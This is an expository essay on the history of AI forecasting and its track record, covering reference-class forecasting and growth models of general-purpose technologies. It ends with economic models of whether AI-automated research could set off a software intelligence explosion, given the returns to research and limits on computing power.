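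Technical progress continued through the slump. The chess ratings that AI Impacts tracked rose steadily, and some of the most important work went on under other names. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's group gave up on writing grammar rules and instead used a huge collection of text, including legal documents from IBM's antitrust cases, to estimate which word was likely to come next. In 1984 a mainframe needed all night to transcribe one sentence this way, but by the late 1990s a home computer could take dictation. IBM did not classify the project as AI, though today's chatbots also learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text. Work on neural networks also continued, mostly outside the leading AI departments, and by 1996 banks were using one to read the numbers on cheques.

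Anyone who judged the technology by the reputation of "AI" in 1999 would have missed both. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the winter metaphor on similar grounds, because AI is a bundle of techniques that keep developing when funding falls, and "winter" implies a season that must return. Many of the 25 British AI specialists Galanos interviewed, mostly between 2017 and 2019, admitted that they sometimes had to exaggerate a little to get money, so the incentive that Moravec described had lasted beyond the 1970s.

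Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, reject the story of alternating summers and winters for a different reason. They call the thinking machine a "technological myth", meaning a set of beliefs that spreads through a culture whether or not it is true. The beliefs include the idea that the brain is a kind of computer and that a machine will soon match it. Science magazines were already printing enthusiastic and sceptical articles side by side in the 1960s, and Ballatore and Natale argue that the dispute itself kept the idea alive. This explains well why people never stopped arguing about AI, but it doesn't show whether a thinking machine will arrive, because a myth in this sense may be true. Their prediction that the wildest hopes are likely to be disappointed again relies on the past record, as everybody else's predictions do.

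### Scoring the forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to measure that record. They took the 95 predictions that gave some date for human-level AI from a collection of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, and reduced each to a single year. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 by other people. They found little support for the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

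Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to the way the spreadsheet was built and read, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The overall clustering of forecasts may still hold, since 34 of the 95 fall in the same ten-year range however the people are divided.

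By 2012, fifteen of the forecasts had failed and the other 80 were still open. No human-level AI existed in 2012, so every forecast that had come due was bound to be wrong. The fifteen failures all follow from that one fact, so they are not fifteen separate pieces of evidence.

The forecasters weren't independent either. Muehlhauser found that 46 of 65 forecasts by individuals came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew one another in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a date in public also tend to name earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

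Muehlhauser concludes that the great wave of overconfidence about human-level AI ran from 1956 to about 1973 and that most researchers learned from it. He found only three forecasts of human-level AI published by individuals from 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec and all based on computer hardware matching the brain. He thinks the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about useful but narrow products, though he calls the evidence mixed. If he is right, the boom in expert systems was a commercial disappointment, and the history of AI contains one large false alarm about human-level machines rather than the many that popular accounts describe.

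Case studies of individual forecasters support the same conclusion. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found experts generally overconfident and explicit models more reliable than their judgement. Better-designed surveys may be somewhat more accurate. Levermore (2023) checked forecasts that AI researchers had made in a 2016 survey and judged them fairly good on which areas would advance fastest. AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in game playing and robotics.

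### Limits that sceptics set

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known early critic of AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he argued that human thought depends on intuition and context that the programs of the day could not capture. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but found it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods.

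Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, which was true enough at the time. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, an MIT program. He protested that he had never set a limit on what computers would do, but many readers had understood him that way. In 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining some 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus was right that people don't play like that, but the machine won without anything resembling a grandmaster's intuition.

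AI researchers also made claims about what programs could not do. In 1977 the linguist Yorick Wilks, like most of his colleagues, stressed that a program needed knowledge of the world to handle language. To parse "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", for example, it would need the facts that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Jelinek's statistical method made great progress without anyone writing such facts down. Elaine Rich's popular 1983 textbook dismissed learning programs that start from random networks, as nearly every leading AI system now does, because "none of them have met with any degree of success".

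In 2011 Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed a test made of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", in which the program must identify what "it" refers to. He thought this would require common sense. By 2019 neural networks were getting about 90 percent of the answers right, and two of the test's designers later concluded that it had not measured common sense. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Haigh tested ChatGPT on altered versions of a famous game-show puzzle in which a car is behind one of three doors. In one version the host opens a door and reveals the car, yet ChatGPT still advised the player to choose a different door. ChatGPT failed all six versions. These failures are good evidence that the chatbot of 2024 was matching a familiar puzzle, but earlier tests like Levesque's suggest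 that such failures may not last.

The most successful sceptics tied their doubts to a method or a short period. In 1966 an official American committee found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and it was right. The librarian Mortimer Taube had argued in 1961 that translation needs an intuition that computers can't have, but free software now translates between dozens of languages. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the Dartmouth project, made the best predictions. In 1961 he suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a different kind of computer, in which groups of components would share each function. In 1963 he wrote that he expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve networks for a decade or two. Neural networks took longer than that, but they now translate and recognise patterns.

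Enthusiasts and sceptics often made the same mistake of treating one task as a measure of general intelligence. Simon's generation thought that a machine able to play great chess would have the core of human intelligence, and many critics thought that a machine without that core could never play great chess.

### How much should the false alarms count?

The early forecasts failed partly because the forecasters had reasons to make them whether or not they were true. A claim of this kind is weak evidence in either direction. By Bayes' rule, a listener should update as follows:

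odds afterwards = odds before × P(claim if AI is near) / P(claim if AI is not near).

Suppose a listener starts with a 10 percent chance that human-level AI is near. If company founders would announce it 95 percent of the time when it is near and 90 percent of the time when it isn't, their announcement raises the chance only to 10.5 percent. The same announcement from a cautious researcher, who would make it 50 percent of the time when human-level AI is near and 10 percent of the time when it isn't, raises the chance to 36 percent. The history of AI is a good reason to give founders' announcements almost no weight, but not a reason to go below 10 percent because of them, since in this example founders are still slightly more likely to make them when human-level AI is near.

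Past failures count directly against a new forecast if the same cause is at work, and part of the old cause remains. Simon's generation generalized from a few impressive demonstrations to all of human thought, and people who now infer from a high exam score that a system can do a lawyer's job are reasoning in much the same way. Money is also still a motive, though it now comes mainly from investors instead of the military.

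Other causes of failed forecasts have weakened. Haigh doubts that chatbots will lead to true intelligence, but notes that companies use modern AI widely, while the older kind rarely worked outside the laboratory. Forecasters can now check claims against what customers pay for and regular measurements of performance, which Simon could not do in 1960. Neural networks are also far larger. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, the most famous of the 1950s, had 512 adjustable weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had 175 billion, so the Perceptron's failure to think was weak evidence about GPT-3.

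Seventy years without human-level AI show that the founders were wrong to expect the problem to take a decade or two with the tools they had. That record is much weaker evidence about how long it will take with present tools, because nobody had tried anything similar on this scale before about 2020.

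## Which past events AI should be compared with

People who discount new AI forecasts because old ones failed assume that the new forecasts resemble the old ones. People who compare AI with electricity, railways or nuclear weapons likewise assume that AI resembles those technologies, and different comparisons lead to very different dates for the same event. The outside view, which bases a forecast on how similar cases turned out, works well for planning a railway, and the reasons it works there explain much of why it is hard to apply to AI.

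### How to build an outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a textbook on decision-making for Israeli schools. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that about a year into the project, he asked everyone to write down how much longer it would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox already knew this when he made his own estimate, which was as optimistic as the others. The team finished eight years later.

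Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's second answer a fluke but defends the method on general grounds. A plan leaves out illnesses, divorces and quarrels with officials, because each is unlikely and nobody can list them all. The time earlier teams took includes the delays caused by such troubles.

On average, railways cost 44.7 percent more than forecast after adjusting for inflation, bridges and tunnels 33.8 percent more, and roads 20.4 percent more, according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) by the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg. The forecasts had not improved in seventy years. Flyvbjerg concluded that planners were either too optimistic or deliberately understating costs to win funding. His remedy is to collect similar finished projects, work out how their costs were distributed, and place the new project within that range. A planner with a £1 billion estimate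 for an ordinary railway would expect to spend about £1.45 billion, and would budget more to be reasonably safe. Britain's transport department adopted the method in 2004.

Reference class forecasting works for railways because many have been finished, a new railway clearly belongs in the same class, and the pressures that distorted past estimates still distort new ones. Flyvbjerg recommends a class broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, and he warns that finding one is harder for unfamiliar technologies. AI is an extreme case, because a narrow class has almost no members and people dispute whether AI belongs in any broad one.

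### What people mean by an "outside view"

People often say they are taking an outside view of AI when they aren't using Flyvbjerg's method. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, listed the ways he remembered people using the term in hundreds of conversations. They included extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting an idea because it sounded like science fiction. One model of AI timelines was on both this list and his list of "inside views". He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a class of past cases, and he complained that people were giving the other methods a reputation they hadn't earned.

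Kokotajlo wanted people to stop using the phrase "outside view" and name their method instead. A reviewer of his post thought this went too far, since people also misuse words like "truth" but still need them. Another reader found it useful to distinguish between reasoning based on patterns and reasoning based on mechanisms. But Kokotajlo's advice is helpful for AI. By his definitions, comparing AI with electricity is an analogy, which can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities than a reference class. The comparison deserves much less trust than Flyvbjerg's railway averages.

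### How soon could AI transform the economy?

AI is usually compared with steam, electricity and computers because they are the best-known general-purpose technologies. Steam's effect on British growth peaked about a century after Watt's engine, American factories gained most from electric motors after about forty years, and the computer boom came about 25 years after the microprocessor. The average delay is 55 years, so if AI followed it, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, its largest effect on productivity would come in about 2077. But the delays also shrank by about half each time. If that continued, the next would last 12 or 13 years, until around 2035. Three cases are too few to choose between these dates.

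The growth gains in this class are also modest. Electricity added perhaps half a percentage point a year to American growth in the 1920s. An extra half point would shorten the world economy's doubling time from about 23 years to 20.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, compared much larger changes. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. On his account, the economy grows at a steady rate for a long time, until a much faster-growing part becomes large enough to determine the overall growth rate. He tried adding these "modes" of growth together, and also tried a version in which a new mode could help or displace the old one.

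| Mode | Doubling time, modes simply added | Doubling time, modes interacting |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Transition | 58 years | none needed |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Hanson prefers the second version, in which each mode is more than a hundred times faster than the last. If the next change were as large as the earlier ones, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The first version gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years. To estimate when the next change might happen, he assumed that the industrial era would produce about as much growth as an earlier era had. This gave dates from 2032 to 2162, and three that had already passed (1963, 1976 and 1996).

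Hanson tested the method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The first version predicted that the economy would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but the version he prefers predicted only 22-fold. This is a respectable result for a century within one mode, but it doesn't test his ability to predict the next mode, because his data contain only two changes of mode, or three counting the growth of animal brains, as he sometimes does.

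David Roodman, writing for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, treated the same history as a single accelerating trend. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), growth depends on the size of the economy, *y*:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*.

If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. Roodman put *B* at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC. At that value, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, each time the economy doubles, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. If the first doubling takes *T* years, all the later doublings, however many, fit into about 2.2*T* years. The curve therefore reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman's median estimate of that date is 2047, with a range of 16 years either way.

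Roodman thinks a curve that reaches infinite output must break down at some point, for instance because innovations take time to spread, but he takes it as a sign that growth could be far less stable than economists usually assume. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

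The world economy has also fallen behind the hyperbolic curve. According to the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, world output took 1,000 years to double by the year 1000, and later doublings took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and, by 1975, 15 years. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took longer still. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise found that growth over the last half-century lagged far behind the long-run trend. Roodman's fitted curve implies that the economy should have grown by about 55 percent between 2019 and 2025, but it grew by about 20 percent.

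Another approach is to estimate how often researchers achieve goals they have long pursued. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and since then had learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had yet built AGI.

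Suppose this person thought at the outset that the first year had a 1 in *N* chance of success. After *n* years of failure, the chance for the following year falls to 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of success at some point in the next *k* years is

*k* / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1).

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's classic rule for such problems sets *N* at 2. After 64 years of failure up to 2020, that gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule also implies that AI research had an even chance of success in its first year, which is too high, so Davidson looked at other fields for a better starting point.

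| Past cases | Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field tried to build | about 1 in 300 | 4% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 | 6% |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | under 1 in 130 | under 8% |
| Major technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | under 1 in 100 | under 9% |

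Davidson considered the ambitious technologies the most informative class and the mathematical conjectures the least, although the conjectures had the best data. His estimate depends less on the choice of class than on what counts as an attempt. If each calendar year is an attempt, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4 percent. If attempts are steps in the total work of AI researchers, it is 8 percent, and if they are steps in computing power, it is 15 percent. Both quantities were growing fast, so a decade would contain many more attempts. He combined these into a central estimate of 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100, though other assumptions he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent by 2036.

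Decades of failure lower these estimates only slightly. Someone who began with a 1 in 300 chance of AGI per year would still have put it at 1 in 364 in 2020. To arrive at a much lower figure, they would have to have believed before the research began that AGI would take many centuries. One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's report, called the approach useless because research has no clear "first trial". Davidson answers that trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might need. This resolves the mathematical problem, but the starting number is still a judgment. His imaginary recluse also knows nothing about what AI systems can do, so anyone who has used one in 2026 has good reason to move well away from 8 percent.

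| Comparison | When | How large the change |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies, average delay | about 2077 | perhaps half a point more growth a year |
| General-purpose technologies, shrinking delay | about 2035 | the same |
| Hanson's growth modes | 2032 to 2162 | output doubles every few weeks to four years |
| Roodman's accelerating trend | 2031 to 2063 | no limit within the model |
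| Davidson's research goals | 8% chance by 2036, 20% by 2100 | not estimated |

Forecasts based on these comparisons overlap a good deal in when they expect change, but not in how large they expect it to be. An economist who expects AI to be like electricity and one who expects a new growth mode could both predict a change in the 2030s and mean different events.

### Is the record of growth good enough?

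Hanson and Roodman both rely on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, examined the sources of such estimates in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). In an influential 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer found that growth rose in proportion to population size. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

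Small errors in ancient population estimates can change whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed down. The figures Kremer used put the world's population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these numbers, it doubled every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years between then and 1500, so growth sped up. If the population in AD 1 was really 1.5 times as large, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,040 years, and growth slowed down. Garfinkel concluded that the data fit a single acceleration around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as a trend stretching back to the first farmers. If he is right, the growth class contains only one well-documented case, which is very little evidence about how often such changes happen.

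Paul Christiano agreed that the ancient data were poor but did not accept the conclusion. He argued that throwing out bad data removes evidence for both theories, and that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, the period with the best records. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, even though any value above zero eventually produces runaway growth. He agreed that the acceleration may have come in bursts. His own model, fitted to data up to 1700, had given only about a 5 percent chance of an economy as large as that of 1820. But a history of growth in bursts doesn't rule out another burst. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* makes the same point and names Hanson's paper as the main attempt to pursue it.

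Economic historians have also revised their account of the Industrial Revolution, the one well-documented case. In 1992 Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley defended their estimate that British output grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1801 to 1831, against an older figure of about 3 percent. Earlier scholars had given too much weight to cotton mills, which grew very quickly, while most people worked in trades that were changing slowly. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in the same year that national totals hide how thoroughly some regions and industries were transformed. Both descriptions can be true, and an observer of AI in 2026 could likewise find software firms changing quickly while the national economy as a whole changes little.

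A gradual Industrial Revolution is consistent with Hanson's preferred curve, in which industry takes over slowly and its share overtakes the older economy's only around 2020. But how long a gradual transition takes depends on how fast the new mode of growth is. Hanson sketched a next transition as smooth as the last one, to an economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks. If that transition first became noticeable in 2041, then by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

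### Historians disagree about AI too

Economic historians who agree on most of these facts still disagree about AI, partly because they compare it with different parts of the past. Joel Mokyr of Northwestern University, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has long stressed how much science depends on its instruments. The telescope and the microscope let people see things they could not have discovered by reasoning alone, and he regards computers and AI as instruments of the same kind. After winning the prize, he said that machines move people to more interesting work and don't simply replace them.

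In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford compared AI with the early Industrial Revolution, when machines replaced skilled craftsmen and wages stagnated for decades while output grew. His *How Progress Ends* (2025) argues that nothing guarantees continued progress, since established firms and governments often block newcomers. He thinks AI will raise growth for long only if it leads to new industries, because an economy can gain only once from doing existing work with fewer people. In 2013 he and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. American employment has since grown by more than 20 million, but they were estimating what machines could technically do and said they were not predicting how many jobs would be lost.

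Robert Gordon, who doubted the computer boom of the 1990s, compares every new technology with electricity, running water and the combustion engine, which he thinks raised living standards in ways that can't be repeated. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, bet him that American productivity would grow by more than 1.8 percent a year through the 2020s. Official figures published in mid-2025 showed that it had grown by about 1.8 percent a year since the end of 2019, so neither man was clearly winning at the halfway point.

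Much of this disagreement is about different outcomes. AI could speed up research as Mokyr hopes, hold down some people's wages as Frey fears, and still bring smaller gains than running water did, as Gordon argues. None of the three expects anything like Hanson's next growth mode, but they specialise in the last three centuries, and no such change has happened since the Industrial Revolution.

### What forecasters have got right since 2021

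Recent forecasts offer some evidence about which forecasting methods work. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the near future. He foresaw the boom in chatbots, the hype around them, and the rise of AI assistants, mostly by extrapolating the growth in model size and spending. He was too cautious in places. He expected AI to match experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but a Meta system finished in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

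His guesses about society were much worse. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate territories, each with its own ideology and software, but it has not divided that completely. The story's fame also makes AI seem more predictable than it was. Many people wrote predictions about the 2020s in 2021, and readers remember this one because it turned out to be fairly accurate.

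*AI 2027* has done reasonably well so far. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the forecast pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, two years of the scenario take about three. The project graded its own work, which is a reason for some caution, and the scenario's most dramatic predictions have not come due. But an overrun of about 50 percent is close to what Flyvbjerg found for railways, so *AI 2027* made roughly the error that an outside view of ambitious plans would have led one to expect.

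Expert panels have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, asked professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13 percent by the middle of 2022 and 52 percent by 2025. The actual score in 2022 was 50 percent. In a separate 2022 tournament, forecasters with outstanding records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Two companies' systems reached that score in July 2025. Progress on such problems had been slow, and the forecasters gave too much weight to that history.

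Experts overestimated how much AI tools would help people at work. Economists predicted that the tools would make experienced programmers 39 percent faster in METR's 2025 trial, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38 percent, but the tools slowed the programmers down. One small trial is weak evidence on its own, but its result is consistent with the surveys of firms.

These records are short, and nobody has collected them systematically, but they suggest using different evidence for different parts of a forecast. Past cases have been a good guide to adoption, which the old causes of delay still slow. They have been a poor guide to when AI would pass a given test, which recent trends predicted better. To estimate when AI will prepare most companies' tax returns, a forecaster might extrapolate from current tests to when it will be accurate enough, perhaps in two years, and then add the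 9 to 16 years that today's adoption rates imply for going from 10 to 90 percent of users. That gives a date in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

That calculation assumes that other people have to adopt the technology, so it doesn't apply to an AI company that uses a new system in its own laboratory the day it is ready. The history of factories and a few years of test scores aren't enough to predict what happens if the company uses that system to improve the next one.

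## Technologies that speed up their own improvement

An AI company that uses its latest system to build the next one is continuing an old practice. Toolmakers, mine owners and chip designers also used their own products to improve those products or make them cheaper, and none of them set off runaway progress.

### Lathes, pumps and chips

A screw-cutting lathe copies the accuracy of its own guide screw, so a good lathe can make parts for another good one. Around 1800 the London engineer Henry Maudslay corrected the errors in his guide screws and used the improved screws to build better lathes. In 1963 Nathan Rosenberg described a wider loop of this kind in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*. American makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars brought similar metal-shaping problems to the same toolmakers. Brown & Sharpe, a Rhode Island firm, designed a milling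 machine in the early 1860s to cut the spiral grooves in drill bits for gun-makers, then sold it to many other industries. Toolmakers also used drill bits and milling machines, so they shared some of the gain.

Steam power had a similar loop. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley and burned coal from the same district. Pumps let miners dig deeper, and the extra coal fueled more engines. British coal output grew from about 3 million tons in 1700 to 15 million in 1800 and 225 million in 1900, so its doubling time fell from roughly 43 years in the 18th century to 26 in the 19th. Steam pumps were only one reason for the faster growth. Output peaked in 1913.

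Of these technologies, computers are the most similar to AI. Intel released its first microprocessor in 1971, and its engineers drew the chip's 2,300 transistors by hand. Designers now use software to place and check tens of billions of transistors on a chip, and they run that software on the previous generation of chips.

In all of these loops, the technology took over a few steps, and people did most of the rest. Two centuries after Newcomen's engine, men with hand tools still cut more than 90 percent of British coal. Other inputs also stayed scarce. Miners had to work deeper and thinner seams, and chip companies had to pay for factories that now cost billions of dollars each.

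Easy ideas run out as well. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled about four times over roughly forty years, while density doubled about twenty times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. Chip research was extremely productive by this measure, but progress didn't accelerate because better chips did not create more chip researchers, whom companies had to recruit and train.

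### A model of the loop

Economists who study AI's feedback on itself mostly start from a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general:

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of a technology and dA/dt is how fast it improves. For AI, *A* can stand for software efficiency, which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much. *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the technology advances.

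Dividing by *A* gives the technology's growth rate, L^λ A^(−β). For this rate to stay constant, L^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so each doubling of labour produces λ/β doublings of the technology. Economists call this ratio *r*, the returns to research. For chips, *r* is about five, based on the figures above.

As long as people do the research, *r* mainly determines how many researchers a field has to hire. It matters much more if AI systems can do all the research, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. *L* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β), which rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* is greater than 1.

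Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−λ) times as long as the one before it.

| λ (equal to *r* here) | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | under 2 months | about 3 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 21 months | about 10 years |

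At λ = 1.2 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than four years, though physical limits would intervene first. A λ above 1 is unusual, since it means that each researcher gets more done as the team grows. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, instead set λ at 1 and let β vary. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling is then 11 percent shorter than the one before, instead of 13 percent.

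In their examples, software first doubles in a month. If *r* is 3, the next three doublings take 19 days, 12 days and just under 8 days. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but the software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to today's pace. A fading feedback loop could therefore keep progress fast for about a year.

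In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". In this model, he is right only if *r* exceeds 1 and machines do all of the designing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines the case where machines can't do all of it. Its model separates gains in efficiency, which let a company run more AI researchers, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do.

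Suppose people still do a tenth of the research, AI does the rest instantly, and no task can be skipped or replaced by more of another. Research then goes ten times as fast, and running more AI researchers can't speed it up further. If a more capable system also did half of the remaining human tasks, the limit would rise to twenty times. Lathes, pumps and chips all sped up their own improvement, but they ran into the same kind of limit because people still did a large share of the work.

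### How large is *r*?

Nobody can yet measure *r* for AI systems that do their own research, so economists estimate it from software that people improved. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) covers five kinds of software.

| Software | Central estimate of *r* | Range with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| The chess program Stockfish | 0.8 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
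| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Four of the five central estimates exceed 1, but the exception, Stockfish, has by far the best data. Its developers published its strength at about 255 dates between 2013 and 2024 and recorded how many tests they ran each day. For each of the other four, Erdil and his co-authors had only one overall rate of improvement and a count of the people who had published on the subject. They began by assuming that *r* could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.03 to 37, with 1 in the middle. A single rate of improvement narrowed that range a great deal, but it can't show whether the formula suits the field.

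Many economists use a quicker method, dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of research effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and its testing by 23 percent, so this method gives an *r* of 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. The choice of method alone can change whether the estimate implies a loop that fades or one that explodes.

Choosing the wrong measure of effort can be just as misleading. Bloom and his co-authors compared the productivity of the whole American economy with its number of researchers, which gives an *r* of about 0.3. When Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found only weak evidence that the number of researchers had affected productivity. Productivity and the number of researchers had risen together so closely that 66 years of data were only about as informative as three for separating the effect of more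 researchers from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find.

Eth and Davidson start from the estimate for image recognition. They raise it to an *r* of about 1 to 4 because developers also improve AI systems after the main training, and because measures of efficiency miss progress that consists of new abilities. But people achieved those gains while computing power was growing fast, so they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a loop that runs on a fixed set of chips. They conclude that an explosion is plausible, though a range that extends so far on both sides of 1 does little to show whether it is likely. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models the process in more detail but draws heavily on the same research by Epoch AI, so its results aren't independent support.

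Even a high *r* can't last forever, because a given set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, and one of them must be the best. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit lies just above human ability, since humans were only the first animals clever enough to do science.

### Would computing power run out?

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If a laboratory had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, the added researchers might design better experiments and so need fewer of them, or they might spend their time waiting for chips. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage of chips eventually halts the gains from adding researchers.

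Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and staff from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years. A company that can easily replace staff with chips should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee, and all four did. The estimate was 2.6, well above 1, the threshold above which the two count as substitutes.

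However, AI models also grew so much that an experiment on a model near the largest size became more expensive, even as each calculation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could afford, instead of its raw computing power, the estimate fell to about zero. Under the first estimate, AI researchers could start an explosion on existing chips if *r* were high enough, but under the second they could do so only if new ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, which Whitfill and Wu think is implausible.

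Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also assumed that every company spent a third as much computing power on research as on training every year, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, and final training runs 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed the same from year to year. But if it changed, both results could be wrong, as they acknowledge.

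Past research suggests some ways around a shortage of computing power. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also look for mistakes before each experiment and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that better algorithms made the largest training runs 2.5 times as efficient each year but small ones only 1.5 times. If new ideas help mainly on bigger machines, a laboratory that stopped adding chips would soon get less from its ideas. Alternatively, researchers may have looked for such ideas only because their machines were growing.

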